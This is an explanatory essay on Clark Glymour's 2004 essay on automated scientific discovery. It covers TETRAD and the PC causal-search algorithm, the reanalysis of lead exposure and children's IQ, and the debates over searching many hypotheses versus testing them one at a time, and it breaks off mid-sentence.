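# Clark Glymour's "The Automation of Discovery" and automated science

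## What Glymour claimed in 2004

Clark Glymour (born 1942) is an American philosopher of science. He founded the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University and, with his students, developed TETRAD, a program that looks for causes in statistical data. In winter 2004 he published "The Automation of Discovery," a nine-page essay in *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Glymour (2004) held that science was in the middle of a "quiet" revolution and that modern computers and new ways of acquiring data had made it possible to automate discovery.

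Automated discovery here means using computer procedures to generate or select scientific hypotheses, as well as to calculate with them. For example, a program that takes hospital records and returns a short list of possible causes of a disease automates part of the discovery, whereas an astronomer who computes a comet's orbit by machine automates only a calculation.

Glymour writes in his university profile that his interest in automated causal explanation began in the 1980s, after a decade of work on how evidence confirms theories. By 2004 he had spent about twenty years building the kind of tool that the essay recommends.

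### Three claims in one essay

The essay mixes claims about what machines already do, what method is best for science, and why scientists resist, though any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

Glymour's descriptive claim is that computers already carry out parts of discovery. He supports it with examples ranging from lead exposure in children to a meteorite-hunting robot in Antarctica. Later writers took up this claim more readily than his others. King, Schuler Costa and colleagues open *Automating Science* with Glymour's sentence about the revolution, then describe laboratory robots that form and test hypotheses. But they find that discovery programs had until then made only a limited general impact on science.

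Glymour also makes a bolder claim about method, that machine search is better than the way scientists have usually worked. Yu (2007) quotes the central passages in a critical reply, *Is automated data mining an emerging paradigm that can supersede hypothesis testing?* Scientists have traditionally proposed one or a few hypotheses and then devised experiments to test them. Glymour calls this the "Popperian" method, after the philosopher Karl Popper, and says it prevailed from the sixteenth century to the end of the twentieth "not because the method was ideal, but because of human limitations". A computer can search vast numbers of hypotheses for the few that have a reasonable chance of being true. Much of the claim's appeal comes from the size of modern data sets. *Automated Search for Causal Relations* notes that statistics textbooks used to work with fewer than ten variables, whereas brain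 imaging and gene-expression studies can involve tens of thousands, often with little background knowledge to narrow the possibilities.

In a passage quoted by Yu, Glymour attributes resistance to automated discovery in "some cases" to conservatism, the defence of academic turf and "simple snobbery". The main rival he names is a "grand craft tradition" of testing hypotheses one at a time. His social claim therefore depends on his methodological one, because if there are good reasons for the tradition, loyalty to it is an argument that needs an answer.

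Glymour had personal grounds for the diagnosis. In *An Academic Biography*, a memoir he wrote at Carnegie Mellon University's request, he describes the reception of *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, the 1993 book in which he, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines set out their methods. One reviewer urged the publisher to reject the book, claiming that its main algorithm could not possibly work. By Glymour's account, the algorithm had two stages on successive pages and the reviewer had failed to turn the page. A sociologist sent a detailed counterexample that rested on a mistake in inverting a matrix. These stories come from only one side, and not all the opposition was of that kind. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright criticised the programme at length for a decade. In *Rabbit Hunting*, Glymour (1999) called her criticism "invariably courteous" and answered it point by point, which is hard to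 reconcile with snobbery as a general explanation.

In the argument Yu reports, machines replace only part of human judgment, although Glymour's title suggests they replace all of it. Computers screen large numbers of hypotheses and so correct oversights of human judgment, and Glymour's criticism of the old method focuses on people's limited ability to compute. The argument doesn't require machines to decide which quantities are worth measuring or which questions are worth asking. *Automated Science* (Kawalec 2012), which cites the essay for its own account of the revolution, makes a similarly modest claim, that the search for the true hypothesis is "no longer an exclusively human task". Glymour had long known the obvious objection, that people are better discoverers because they have special knowledge that computers lack. It comes first in the list in *Objections to Discovery by Computer*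 (Spirtes, Scheines and colleagues 1987), a chapter he co-wrote.

### Where TETRAD came from

In the memoir for Carnegie Mellon University, Glymour traces the project to a leave in the mountains of western Virginia, when he read papers by the sociologists Hubert Blalock and Herbert Costner. They had shown, for a few simple cases, that rival causal explanations imply different statistical patterns in the data. Glymour wondered whether an algorithm could find all such patterns in any data set and work out which explanations accounted for them.

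The pattern that gave the program its name is much older. Around 1900 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed what follows if a single hidden cause lies behind four test scores and the scores do not influence one another. Write r₁₂ for the correlation between scores 1 and 2, and so on. Then

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃.

If score 1 has correlation a₁ with the hidden cause, score 2 has correlation a₂, and so on, then r₁₂ = a₁a₂, and each of the three products equals a₁a₂a₃a₄. The equations therefore depend only on the causal structure, not on how strong the individual influences are, and anyone with the four scores can test them.

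In 1982 Scheines was a graduate student working with Glymour at the University of Pittsburgh, trying to work out a general account of which causal structures imply which "tetrad" equations. In *Computation and Causation*, Scheines describes sessions in which they worked through one example several times and got a different answer each time. Glymour finally suggested that Scheines write a program to do the calculations. By 1984 the group had an automatic procedure for correcting a causal model that a researcher supplied. The 1987 book *Discovering Causal Structure* described it. Glymour later said the book's general point was that social scientists usually consider very few alternative explanations, although algorithms can find the others. The group had therefore already reached the methodological claim of 2004, but it lacked a general link between causes and statistics beyond the simple linear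 models it had studied. It found that link around 1988 in the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

### How a program infers direction without an experiment

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It is symmetric, so by itself it cannot show which of the two is the cause. A partial correlation measures what remains of the relationship between A and B after one has subtracted from each the part that a third quantity, C, predicts. The formula is

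r(AB given C) = (r_AB − r_AC · r_BC) / √[(1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)].

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. By Scheines's definition, the first directly causes the second if the probabilities for the second would change when one intervened to set the first to different values while holding every other variable in the diagram fixed.

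Any two variables in such a graph can stand in four relations (no arrow, an arrow either way, or both), so n variables allow 4 raised to the power n(n−1)/2 graphs. That is 64 for three variables and about 4.7 × 10²¹ for nine, even without unmeasured causes. Checking them one by one is infeasible, so a search procedure is needed. Glymour (2012), in *The Theory of Search Is the Economics of Discovery*, defines a search procedure as a function that takes a sample of data and returns one or more hypotheses from the hypothesis space, the set of all hypotheses under consideration. This makes it a kind of statistical estimator, so the usual criteria for estimators apply. The most basic is consistency, which means that, under stated assumptions, its answer converges to the truth as the sample grows without limit.

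Three variables are enough to see direction emerge from correlations. Let A, B and E be independent, each with a bell-curve distribution and variance 1, and let

C = A + B + E.

A and B cause C, and E stands for everything else that affects C. A researcher records A, B and C for many cases but does not know the equation.

A and B are uncorrelated. The variance of C is 3, so A and B each have a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with C. Putting these numbers into the formula gives (0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5, so A and B are negatively correlated once C is taken into account. This happens because A, B and E add up to C, so when C is fixed, a higher A tends to go with a lower B. For example, if C is 0 and A is 2, then B and E must add up to −2, and the best guess for B is −1.

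By comparison, in a chain, A → C → B, C = A + E₁ and B = C + E₂, where the added terms are again independent with variance 1.

| | A → C ← B | A → C → B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of A and C | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of B and C | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Correlation of A and B | 0 | 0.58 |
| Partial correlation of A and B given C | −0.5 | 0 |

In the chain, A and B are correlated only through C, so the correlation disappears once C is known. The two structures produce opposite patterns of correlation, which a program can detect.

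Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, describe the PC algorithm, named after the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts by drawing a line between every pair of variables. It erases the line between any two that are independent, then between any two that are independent given a third, then given two others, and so on, recording which variables it took into account each time. Then it looks for trios in which A and B each have a line to C but none to each other. If it erased the line between A and B without taking C into account, it turns the two remaining lines into arrows pointing at C. For the data in the first column, it returns A → C ← B.

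For the chain it returns two lines without arrowheads, and it is right to do so. The reversed chain, B → C → A, and the common cause, A ← C → B, also make A and B correlated, with a partial correlation of zero. More data will not help, because each of these structures can reproduce the chain's numbers exactly. Let C have variance 2, let A be half of C plus independent noise of variance 1/2, and let B be C plus independent noise of variance 1. Now C is a common cause, and yet every variance and correlation is the same as in the chain. The slides by Scheines, Spirtes and Glymour, in *Automatic Causal Discovery*, give the general rule, which Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1988. Two graphs without feedback loops imply the same independences exactly when they have the same lines and the same "unshielded colliders", that is, the same places where two arrows meet at a variable and their starting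 points have no line between them. The chain, its reverse and the common cause have no colliders at all. (If the noise does not follow a bell curve, other methods can sometimes tell them apart.)

The example also shows how regression, a routine method, can give the wrong answer. A has no effect on B, but if a researcher regresses B on A and C with enough data, the coefficient on A comes out at −0.5, which looks like evidence that A lowers B. The mistake comes from including C, an effect of B, among the predictors.

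### What the inference assumes

Inferring causal arrows from correlations requires assumptions beyond the correlations themselves. One is the causal Markov condition, which states that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its effects can carry further information about it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Philosophy's Tetrad Project Awarded International AI Honor* (2020) illustrates this with a virus. Exposure causes infection, and infection causes symptoms. If exposure can cause symptoms only through infection, then once we know whether someone is infected, knowing whether they were exposed does not help predict their symptoms.

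Faithfulness is the converse premise that any independence between variables comes from the causal structure, not from effects that happen to cancel. In Scheines's example, a tax rate raises revenue directly and lowers it by slowing the economy. If the two effects were exactly equal, tax rates and revenue would be uncorrelated although one causes the other. The same kind of cancellation can make the PC algorithm err with just three variables. Suppose C = A + E₁ and B = C − A + E₂. A raises B through C and lowers it directly by the same amount, so A and B are uncorrelated. The algorithm returns A → C ← B, which reverses the arrow between C and B.

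Cartwright attacked this premise, and *Rabbit Hunting* reviews her example. Texas and Georgia gave randomly chosen ex-prisoners monthly payments for six months and found that their rearrest rates were no different from other ex-prisoners'. The project's leaders nevertheless concluded that payments reduce crime. They supposed that the money also discouraged people from working, that unemployment led to crime, and that this increase in crime had cancelled out the reduction. Glymour and his co-authors thought it more likely that the payments had no effect. Cartwright replied that whether unemployment leads to crime is an empirical question, which shouldn't be settled by a general bias against causal connections. Glymour answered that anyone can explain away any finding by imagining hidden causes that cancel perfectly, and that on Cartwright's view even a randomised experiment could not show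 that a treatment has no effect.

That is a good answer to exact cancellation, which requires the numbers to match perfectly. Near-cancellation is harder to dismiss. If the direct effect of A in the last example is −0.9 instead of −1, the correlation between A and B is about 0.07, which is usually too small to distinguish from zero with a few hundred cases. Glymour and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this type are in general consistent only in the limit. Without an assumption stronger than faithfulness, the methods provide no error probabilities for a sample of a given size and no confidence intervals for the graph.

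The simple example also assumes that there is no latent common cause, meaning an unmeasured quantity that affects two of the measured ones. Without this premise, the correlation between A and C might come from a hidden U that affects both. Scheines shows that the same pattern of independences, with only the Markov condition and faithfulness, still supports the weaker conclusion that C causes neither A nor B.

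Adding a fourth variable makes it possible to infer more. Let D = C + F, where F is new independent noise. A and B remain independent of each other, and each becomes independent of D once C is known. Scheines reports that these three facts imply that C directly causes D and that no hidden common cause links the two, even without assuming that hidden causes are absent. Glymour thinks the slogan that correlation does not imply causation holds for a single pair of variables, but that statisticians wrongly extended it to larger systems, where each further variable can rule out explanations that a pair leaves open.

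## What the computers did in the essay's examples

Glymour opens the essay with a list of recent findings in which machines did very different jobs. In one, a kidney transplant surgeon measured the behaviour of rat genes that had been aboard the space shuttle. In another, a robot picked meteorites out of a field of stones. The first item, a study of lead poisoning, comes closest to the essay's thesis because a program helped choose between causal explanations.

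### Lead and children's intelligence

Glymour credits "a team of data analysts working in Holland" with predicting, about eight years earlier, that low-level lead exposure was more dangerous to children's cognitive development than people had thought. The team was almost certainly Richard Scheines of Carnegie Mellon, Herbert Hoijtink of Utrecht and Anne Boomsma of Groningen. The dates roughly fit: Scheines presented the analysis in January 1997 in *Estimating Latent Causal Inferences*, and he, Hoijtink and Boomsma gave a further account in *Bayesian Estimation and Testing of Structural Equation Models* (1999).

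The data came from the epidemiologist Herbert Needleman, who measured lead in the baby teeth of children in Massachusetts. Teeth accumulate lead throughout childhood, whereas the level in blood can fluctuate widely within a day. Needleman's first analysis, in 1979, didn't persuade the US Environmental Protection Agency, which concluded that the data neither supported nor refuted the claim that such low doses cause harm. In 1985 he and two colleagues analyzed the data again using multiple regression. They began with almost 40 variables besides lead and used a stepwise procedure, which repeatedly discards the variable that adds least to the prediction. Five remained: the mother's and father's ages at the child's birth, the mother's years of education, the number of earlier births and the parents' IQ.

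For 221 children, the coefficient on lead was −0.143 in standardised units. A child whose tooth lead was one standard deviation above average would thus score 0.143 standard deviations, or about two points, lower in verbal IQ than an otherwise similar child with average tooth lead.

Steve Klepper and Mark Kamlet, economists at Carnegie Mellon, objected that Needleman had ignored measurement error. A mother's schooling, for instance, is only a rough measure of how stimulating a home is, so controlling for schooling only partly controls for differences between homes. If children in more stimulating homes also take in less lead, the regression attributes some of the homes' effect to lead and overestimates the harm lead does. Error in the lead measurement usually makes lead look less harmful than it is.

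A model that allows for all these errors has more unknowns than the data can determine. Klepper found a way to put limits on lead's effect if one could limit the errors. But to be sure the effect was negative, one had to assume that error made up no more than about 5 percent of the variance in the father's age, which stood in for everything about the father that might influence a child's IQ. Klepper thought this assumption unreasonable and judged the evidence indecisive.

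*Estimating Latent Causal Influences* (Scheines 2001) describes the next step, which was to run TETRAD's FCI algorithm on the correlations among Needleman's variables. FCI is related to the PC algorithm but, unlike PC, it allows for unmeasured common causes. Both algorithms drop a variable if its correlation with the child's IQ is zero or disappears when some of the other variables are controlled for, whereas regression checks only the case where all the others are controlled for at once.

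The child's IQ had a correlation of −0.0003 with the father's age and 0.05 with the mother's age. Its correlation with the number of earlier births was −0.17, but this shrank to −0.114 after controlling for the mother's education, too weak to be significant in a sample of this size. The program dropped all three, the same three variables for which Klepper's method had needed implausible assumptions. A new regression on lead, the mother's education and the parents' IQ explained 24.3 percent of the variation in IQ, down from 27.1 percent, and lead's coefficient changed to −0.177.

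The program dropped the parents' ages by assuming faithfulness, the premise that real effects don't cancel. In Needleman's regression, the mother's age raises IQ (0.237) and the father's age lowers it (−0.204). Because the two ages have a correlation of 0.85, these effects largely offset each other, and neither age by itself correlates much with IQ. Faithfulness rules out such a coincidence, so the program treated the ages as irrelevant. But if older mothers really do raise IQ and older fathers really do lower it, the program discarded two real causes. The essay's leading example may therefore contain the kind of near-cancellation that worries Cartwright. Scheines concedes that faithfulness is "not uncontroversial".

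The smaller model still had 13 unknowns and only 10 variances and covariances to determine them, so Scheines used Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with a prior distribution describing how plausible each value was beforehand. Needleman's best guess was that 20 percent of the variance in tooth lead was error, with a range from 0 to 40 percent. For the mother's education and the parents' IQ, the best guess was 30 percent, with a range from 0 to 60. TETRAD then drew 50,000 sets of values in proportion to their plausibility given the prior and the data. Lead's average coefficient was −0.215, with a 95 percent interval from −0.420 to −0.038.

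| Analysis | Variables controlled for | Lead's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Needleman's 1985 regression | Both parents' ages, earlier births, mother's education, parents' IQ | −0.143 |
| Regression after TETRAD's selection | Mother's education, parents' IQ | −0.177 |
| The same, allowing for measurement error | Mother's education, parents' IQ | −0.215 |

Kawalec writes that TETRAD helped to show an effect "twice as large" as Needleman's, citing the 1999 study and Glymour's essay. Going by the published coefficients, the effect is about 50% larger. Even that increase is uncertain, because Needleman's estimate of −0.143 lies well inside the new interval. The reanalysis strengthened the case that lead does harm but didn't establish that it does more harm than Needleman had estimated.

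About half of the increase came from dropping variables and half from allowing for measurement error, and the second half needs no search at all. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the effects of true lead exposure, home stimulation and genetic factors. With the best guesses about error and the published correlations, they satisfy

0.8b₁ − 0.14b₂ − 0.06b₃ = −0.23
−0.14b₁ + 0.7b₂ + 0.53b₃ = 0.41
−0.06b₁ + 0.53b₂ + 0.7b₃ = 0.40.

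The 0.8 is the share of the variance in tooth lead that isn't error, and the two 0.7s are the corresponding shares for education and parents' IQ. The right-hand sides are the correlations with the child's IQ. Solving by hand gives b₁ ≈ −0.21, almost exactly what the 50,000 draws gave, so the simulation mainly added the interval around that number.

The search mattered more for the sign of the effect than for its size. When Scheines put back all six of Needleman's variables and allowed substantial error in the father's age, the simulation did not converge. It converged when he assumed very small errors, but the distribution of lead's effect was then "substantially different", with plotted values from −0.34 to 0.31. *Automated Search for Causal Relations* reports that in Klepper's larger model the 95 percent interval included zero under several priors. The confident conclusion therefore depends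 on TETRAD's smaller model.

Klepper's objection applied even to that model. His method guarantees a negative effect only if error accounts for less than 71 percent of the variance in tooth lead, 46.5 percent in the mother's education and 45.7 percent in the parents' IQ. In 2001, Scheines was "reasonably confident" of this combination. But he and his colleagues had called the limit for home stimulation "a bit suspect", and their own prior allowed errors of up to 60 percent.

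The search did not establish that lead was a cause, either. The FCI algorithm also keeps a variable when an unmeasured common cause links it to the outcome, so its result was compatible with some other factor that both exposed children to lead and lowered their IQ. Scheines chose a model in which lead acts on IQ, and *Automated Search for Causal Relations* calls choosing that type of model an assumption.

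Glymour nevertheless took the correct side in the dispute. *Expert Statistical Testimony and Epidemiological Evidence*, by Fienberg, Glymour and Scheines, presents it as an imaginary lawsuit, using Needleman's data. The landlord's expert reruns the analysis 10,000 times with different guesses about omitted variables and never finds a significant effect. The results depend heavily on the assumed correlation between lead and home quality, which the landlord's expert puts at −0.47 and the tenants' expert at −0.10. The tenants' expert also presents a Bayesian estimate with a different set of control variables, and its interval, from −0.496 to 0.117, includes zero.

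The finding that lead harms children lasted mainly because researchers went on to study other children. Agreement with other studies convinced Fienberg and colleagues that there was "little doubt" about the harm. They cite a review of studies of lead in blood and teeth, which found that a typical doubling of a child's lead burden was associated with a loss of one to two IQ points. Later, in *Do Low Levels of Blood Lead Reduce Children's Future Test Scores?*, Aizer, Currie and colleagues followed children born in Rhode Island between 1997 and 2005 and found that reducing even historically low lead levels improved their reading scores. They used the introduction of a lead-removal programme to deal with confounding and measurement error, the same problems that had troubled Needleman's critics.

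### Minerals and meteorites

In Glymour's next example, a computer identified minerals in rocks from a California desert lake as accurately as human experts at the site. The computer had only the rocks' spectra, the amounts of light they reflect at each wavelength, while the experts could also examine the rocks themselves. The lake was probably Silver Lake, where researchers rehearsed a planetary mission in 1999 with a rover called Marsokhod.

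At least two programs came out of this work, and they differ in how much they left to people. In *Autonomous identification of carbonates using near-IR reflectance spectra*, Gazis and Roush (2001) describe a system they built that looks for dips in the spectrum near 2.33 and 2.5 micrometres, where carbonates absorb light, and applies fixed rules to them. They tested it during the rover trials in February 1999. The expertise in such a system is in the rules, which people supply.

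In *Automated Remote Sensing with Near Infrared Reflectance Spectra* (2002), Ramsey, Gazis and colleagues, including Glymour, instead adapted a search procedure for Bayes nets, the networks of probabilities that underlie causal graphs. They reported that it identified the most common classes of carbonates at least as reliably as human experts, a narrower result than the essay's "minerals" suggests. The result is still striking because the method came from causal inference, and whether a rock contains carbonate isn't a question about causes.

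Apostolopoulos, Wagner and colleagues report that Nomad, the robot in Antarctica, found and classified five meteorites at Elephant Moraine in January 2000, the first that a robot had discovered there. Nomad steered itself, moved its instruments up to a rock and classified it with a Bayesian method, which combines how common meteorites are with how well the sensor readings fit a meteorite or an ordinary stone. People had built the robot and taken it to a site where meteorites lie exposed on the ice.

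Five finds show the system worked in the field, but they don't measure its accuracy. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 rocks are meteorites, and that a robot recognises 90 percent of them but mistakes 5 percent of ordinary rocks for meteorites. For every 1,000 rocks, it will find nine meteorites and raise about 50 false alarms. Its recall, the share of meteorites it finds, is 90 percent, but its precision, the share of its reported meteorites that are genuine, is only about 15 percent. Any search for rare things faces this problem, including a search for the few true hypotheses among many false ones.

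### Genes, cells and vegetation

The list also includes a team of biologists and computer scientists who determined which yeast genes are controlled by any of about a hundred regulator genes. The robot scientist Adam later formed and tested hypotheses about yeast too, as King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) describe in *The automation of science*. Gene regulation, with its thousands of variables, looks like an ideal subject for causal search, and Scheines mentions in *Computation and Causation* that Glymour's group had begun to work on it.

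The data usually came from microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. In 2003 Tianjiao Chu and others in Glymour's group warned that any method that infers regulation from correlations can give wrong results on such data, because each measurement combines the activity of many cells.

To see why, suppose that gene X influences gene Z only through gene Y, and that X is on in half of all cells. Y is equally likely to produce 0 or 1 units when X is off, and 0 or 2 units when X is on. Z turns on only if Y produces 2 units. In a single cell, once we know how much Y produces, knowing whether X is on doesn't help us predict Z.

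Now suppose we measure two cells together and Y's total is 2. If each cell produced 1 unit of Y, X and Z were off in both cells. If one cell produced 2 units and the other 0, X was on in at least one cell and Z was on in one. X's total therefore carries information about Z's total even when we know Y's total. A search procedure would keep the line between X and Z and might report that X regulates Z directly.

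Measuring more cells doesn't remove the partial correlation of X and Z given Y, which is about 0.67 in this example. Adding up independent cells multiplies every variance and covariance by the number of cells, so the partial correlation is the same for ten cells as for ten million. It would be zero, both in each cell and in the total, if the genes influenced one another linearly, but genes that switch on at a threshold don't respond linearly.

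Daniel Handley and others in the group added in 2004 that microarray measurements could be unreliable, so Klepper's objection applies here too. If the reading for Y is noisy, taking it into account removes only part of the correlation between X and Z, and the search again finds a direct link that doesn't exist. These warnings don't refute the yeast study, because biologists can also detect where a regulator protein attaches to DNA, and that evidence doesn't depend on correlations between the activity of genes. But the warnings, which come from people who wanted such searches to succeed, do count against treating the large amount of genetic data as ready for causal search.

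In another of Glymour's examples, climate researchers traced the global increase in vegetation over twenty years "and its causes". Satellites can do much of the recording, but explaining the increase requires separating the effects of temperature, rainfall, sunlight and other influences that change together. Glymour's group later applied causal search to climate data. *Automated Search for Causal Relations* describes a 2008 study by Chu and Glymour of six climate indices, such as the pressure difference between Darwin and Tahiti, over 504 months. The algorithm's output agreed with expert opinion about which indices drive the others, which is reassuring about the method but added nothing to what experts already believed about those drivers.

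### Four kinds of automation

Automated measurement, such as recording gene activity or the greenness of the land, supports Glymour's premise that science has new ways of acquiring data. But a machine that only measures does not generate or select hypotheses.

When Nomad classified a stone as a meteorite, it selected a hypothesis over the alternative on its own. But it had very few hypotheses to choose from, and people had defined them in advance. Such systems show that a machine can do an expert's classifying, but not that machines can search vast numbers of explanations, as the essay claims.

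Statistical analysis estimates quantities within a model that somebody has already chosen. The 50,000 draws in the lead study are an example of this. They required a computer, but the computer automated only a calculation, as with the astronomer's comet orbit.

Causal search chooses between the models themselves, so it supports the thesis most directly. In the lead study it made up only one step, removing three variables, and no experiment could check that step because researchers may not randomly assign children to lead exposure. Better tests come from outside the essay's opening list.

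*Automated Search for Causal Relations* describes a study of *Spartina*, a salt-marsh grass, in North Carolina's Cape Fear estuary. The biologist Rick Linthurst had taken five samples at each of nine sites and measured 14 properties, mostly of the soil, that might affect growth. One regression pointed to potassium and copper as causes, while others pointed to acidity, magnesium, calcium and copper. The PC algorithm found that only acidity could be a direct cause, and the result was the same at three thresholds for statistical significance.

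Linthurst had also grown the grass in a greenhouse at controlled levels of acidity and salt. Acidity affected growth at every level of salt, but salt mattered only at a nearly neutral pH of 6. Almost all the wild samples were much more acidic or more alkaline than that, so the experiment agreed with the algorithm over the range covered by the algorithm's data. It would have been wrong to conclude that salt never matters. The test was also retrospective, because Linthurst had reported the experiment in his 1979 thesis, before the algorithm existed.

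The same survey describes a failure in which the PC algorithm, given data on 398 cars, concluded that fuel economy causes a car's weight and horsepower, which Glymour and his co-authors call "clearly false". A newer algorithm that allows for curved relationships got the direction of causation right. The researchers could tell which answer was better because people already know how cars work, but they couldn't check a search among thousands of unfamiliar genes in this way.

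## Searching many hypotheses or testing one at a time

Where nobody already knows the answer, as with thousands of unfamiliar genes, the argument for searching has to rest on the method itself. Glymour argued in 2004 that the number of possible hypotheses is vast and that scientists tested them one at a time only because they lacked computing power. He concluded that scientists should search the hypotheses now that computers have removed that limit.

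### The haystack

Ramsey, Zhang and Glymour (2019), in *The Evaluation of Discovery*, put the number of possible causal graphs on 1,000 variables at about 9.34 × 10³⁰⁰⁷²⁸. (There are 999,000 possible arrows, each either present or absent, so the exact number is 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰, which is closer to 9.24 × 10³⁰⁰⁷²⁸.)

In a passage that Yu quotes, Glymour compares the traditional method to looking for a needle in a haystack by pulling out one thing at a time and checking whether it has a hole in one end, "until you find the needle or until civilization comes to an end". Yu describes the alternative as setting the haystack on fire and blowing away the ashes.

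A search procedure can do something similar because a single test can rule out many hypotheses. Since "no arrow" is only one of the four possible relations between two variables, a program that finds no direct link between them rules out three-quarters of all the graphs at once. In *The Theory of Search Is the Economics of Discovery (part 2)*, Glymour (2012) writes that a test that eliminates one hypothesis is "not much help", but that one that eliminates a big class of them is helpful.

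The haystack comparison is unfair to the old method, though, because scientists usually have some idea where to look rather than picking hypotheses at random. Part 1 of the same essay gives an example. In March 1781 the astronomer William Herschel noticed a disc-like object, now known as Uranus, that could have been a comet, a planet or an odd kind of star. When he changed the telescope's magnification, the object's brightness changed more than a fixed star's would. Later it moved, which ruled out a star. Astronomers had seen many comets but had never discovered a planet, so they first tried to fit a comet's parabolic orbit. New observations contradicted each attempt, so they tried a circle and finally an ellipse, which fitted.

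Glymour concludes that testing is "a cog in the machine of search", not a separate stage that begins once someone has thought of a hypothesis. That seems right, but the astronomers considered only a handful of hypotheses and tried them one after another, much as in the tradition Glymour criticises in the 2004 essay. They succeeded because they knew which to try first. The argument for machine search is therefore strongest where people have little idea which hypotheses are likely, as in studies of thousands of genes.

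### Searching before computers

Yu doubts that scientists of the last few centuries mostly followed Popper's method, and suspects that Glymour described what philosophers thought scientists did. Yu offers little evidence for this, but Glymour later supplied plenty in his history of astronomy, where he describes astronomers from Ptolemy to Kepler as data miners.

According to Ramsey and colleagues, Kepler worked through many measurements of the planets' positions until he arrived at the ellipse. Early in the twentieth century Gilbert Walker, an official in British India, collected weather reports from around the world, calculated correlations among them, and settled on what we now call El Niño as the cause of failed monsoons. Glymour (2022), in *Good Data Dredging*, adds the chemists Cannizzaro and Mendeleev as scientists who also found a hypothesis in data and took the same data as evidence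 for it.

If this history is right, the second premise of Glymour's 2004 argument is wrong as he stated it, because some of the most successful scientists of the period were searching. His conclusion is easier to defend than the premise. A lack of computing power still explains why nobody searched among a thousand variables, and the history shows that some searches succeeded, though a list of famous successes doesn't show how often such searches failed. The "revolution" would be smaller, since computers let scientists do much more of something they had long done by hand.

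### A needle that may not be there

Yu also objects that the correct hypothesis may not be among those searched, since a search can find only hypotheses that its variables can express. Yu's example is James Gregory, a mineralogist who went to South Africa in 1868 and concluded that it had no diamonds. He thought any found there must have come from ostriches that had swallowed them elsewhere. Geologists associated diamonds with volcanoes, which the South African mainland lacks, and Gregory had never heard of kimberlite pipes, the columns of rock in which diamonds reach the surface. Yu argues that a computer programmed with Gregory's geology would have made the same mistake.

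The mineral programs from Glymour's group had a similar problem. Yu notes that algorithms trained to recognise carbonates did poorly when the test data contained large amounts of minerals missing from the training examples.

Yu's other example is weaker. In 1994 Marek Druzdzel and Glymour used TETRAD to study why students stay at American colleges. They reported an "apparently robust" finding that retention depends directly on the average test scores of incoming students. Yu and colleagues later analysed records from Arizona State University and found that retention was tied to whether students came from within the state and whether they lived on campus, but apparently not to test scores. Yu blames the difference on the choice of variables. But Druzdzel and Glymour compared colleges, while Yu and colleagues studied students at a single university. Colleges with higher-scoring students could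 keep a larger share of them even if scores made no difference within Arizona State.

Some programs, such as the FCI algorithm, can indicate that two variables share an unmeasured cause, although the philosopher Carl Hempel had argued that computers could not introduce unobserved quantities. FCI doesn't identify the cause, so a person still has to.

Yu's main argument comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", Goodman's invented word for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The same observations support contradictory predictions about later emeralds, and no amount of data or computing can settle which word to use. The puzzle is real, but it applies equally to someone who proposes that all emeralds are green and then tests it. Yu concedes that every rival method has the same problem, so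 the argument gives no reason to prefer testing to searching.

Yu concludes that the two should work "hand in hand". Glymour et al. (1997) had taken a similar view, defining data mining as the analysis of existing data and leaving the design of experiments to statistics. One of the best examples in *Good Data Dredging* also combines them. Researchers ran the PC algorithm on data from only 47 thale cress plants to find which of more than 19,000 genes affect when the plant sends up its flower stem. They then tested the results by experiment.

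### A hundred tests

Statisticians have a more specific objection to searching. A significance test rejects a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, if the data would be improbable were it true. At the usual 0.05 level, the test rejects a true null hypothesis 5 percent of the time. If someone independently tests 100 true null hypotheses, they will reject five on average, and the chance of rejecting at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 percent.

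Glymour replies that the same arithmetic applies to 100 scientists who test one hypothesis each. About five of them will get a significant result, and if journals publish only significant results, readers will see five discoveries, all of them false. The reply is correct, but it shows only that testing one hypothesis at a time has the same problem, so a search still needs some protection against false alarms.

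One protection against false alarms is a stricter significance threshold. The statistician James Berger gives an example from genetics in an abstract published by the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2022) in *Slides from PSA22 symposium*. Testing 20 diseases against 100,000 genes means testing 2 million null hypotheses. If all were true, the 0.05 level would produce about 100,000 false alarms. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, the level recommended in 2007, it would produce about one. A stricter threshold also makes weak but real effects harder to detect.

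### Exploratory and confirmatory research

At the 2016 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, Glymour argued for the claim in the title of his talk and manuscript, *Exploratory Research is More Reliable than Confirmatory Research*. He used "confirmatory research" to mean testing one or a few hypotheses chosen without looking at the data. Exploratory research takes its hypotheses from the data.

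His main opponent was John Ioannidis, whose 2005 paper on why most published findings are false had called exploratory research especially unreliable. Let R be the ratio of true to false relationships in a field, and let power be the chance that a test detects a true one. Ioannidis showed that a positive result is more likely true than false only if

power × R > significance level.

With power of 0.8 and a significance level of 0.05, a positive result is at least as likely to be true as false only if the hypotheses tested include at least one true relationship for every 16 false ones. Among thousands of genes, true relationships are probably much rarer than that.

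Glymour answered with simulations, in which the researcher knows the true graph because the researcher made it. He generated data for 1,000 variables and tested 100 randomly chosen pairs for independence. The result was 57 percent false positives at the 0.01 level and 59 percent at 0.05. On the same kind of problem a search procedure called PC-Max had a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 96 percent. Another procedure, FGES, did well even on far larger graphs, always with only 1,000 cases:

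| Variables | True links | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 98.9% | 94.8% |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 99.8% | 94.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 93.9% | 94.8% |

These figures ignore the direction of the arrows. For a million variables, precision for direction was 83 percent.

FGES starts with no links and repeatedly adds the one that most improves a score, then removes links as long as that improves the score further. The score is

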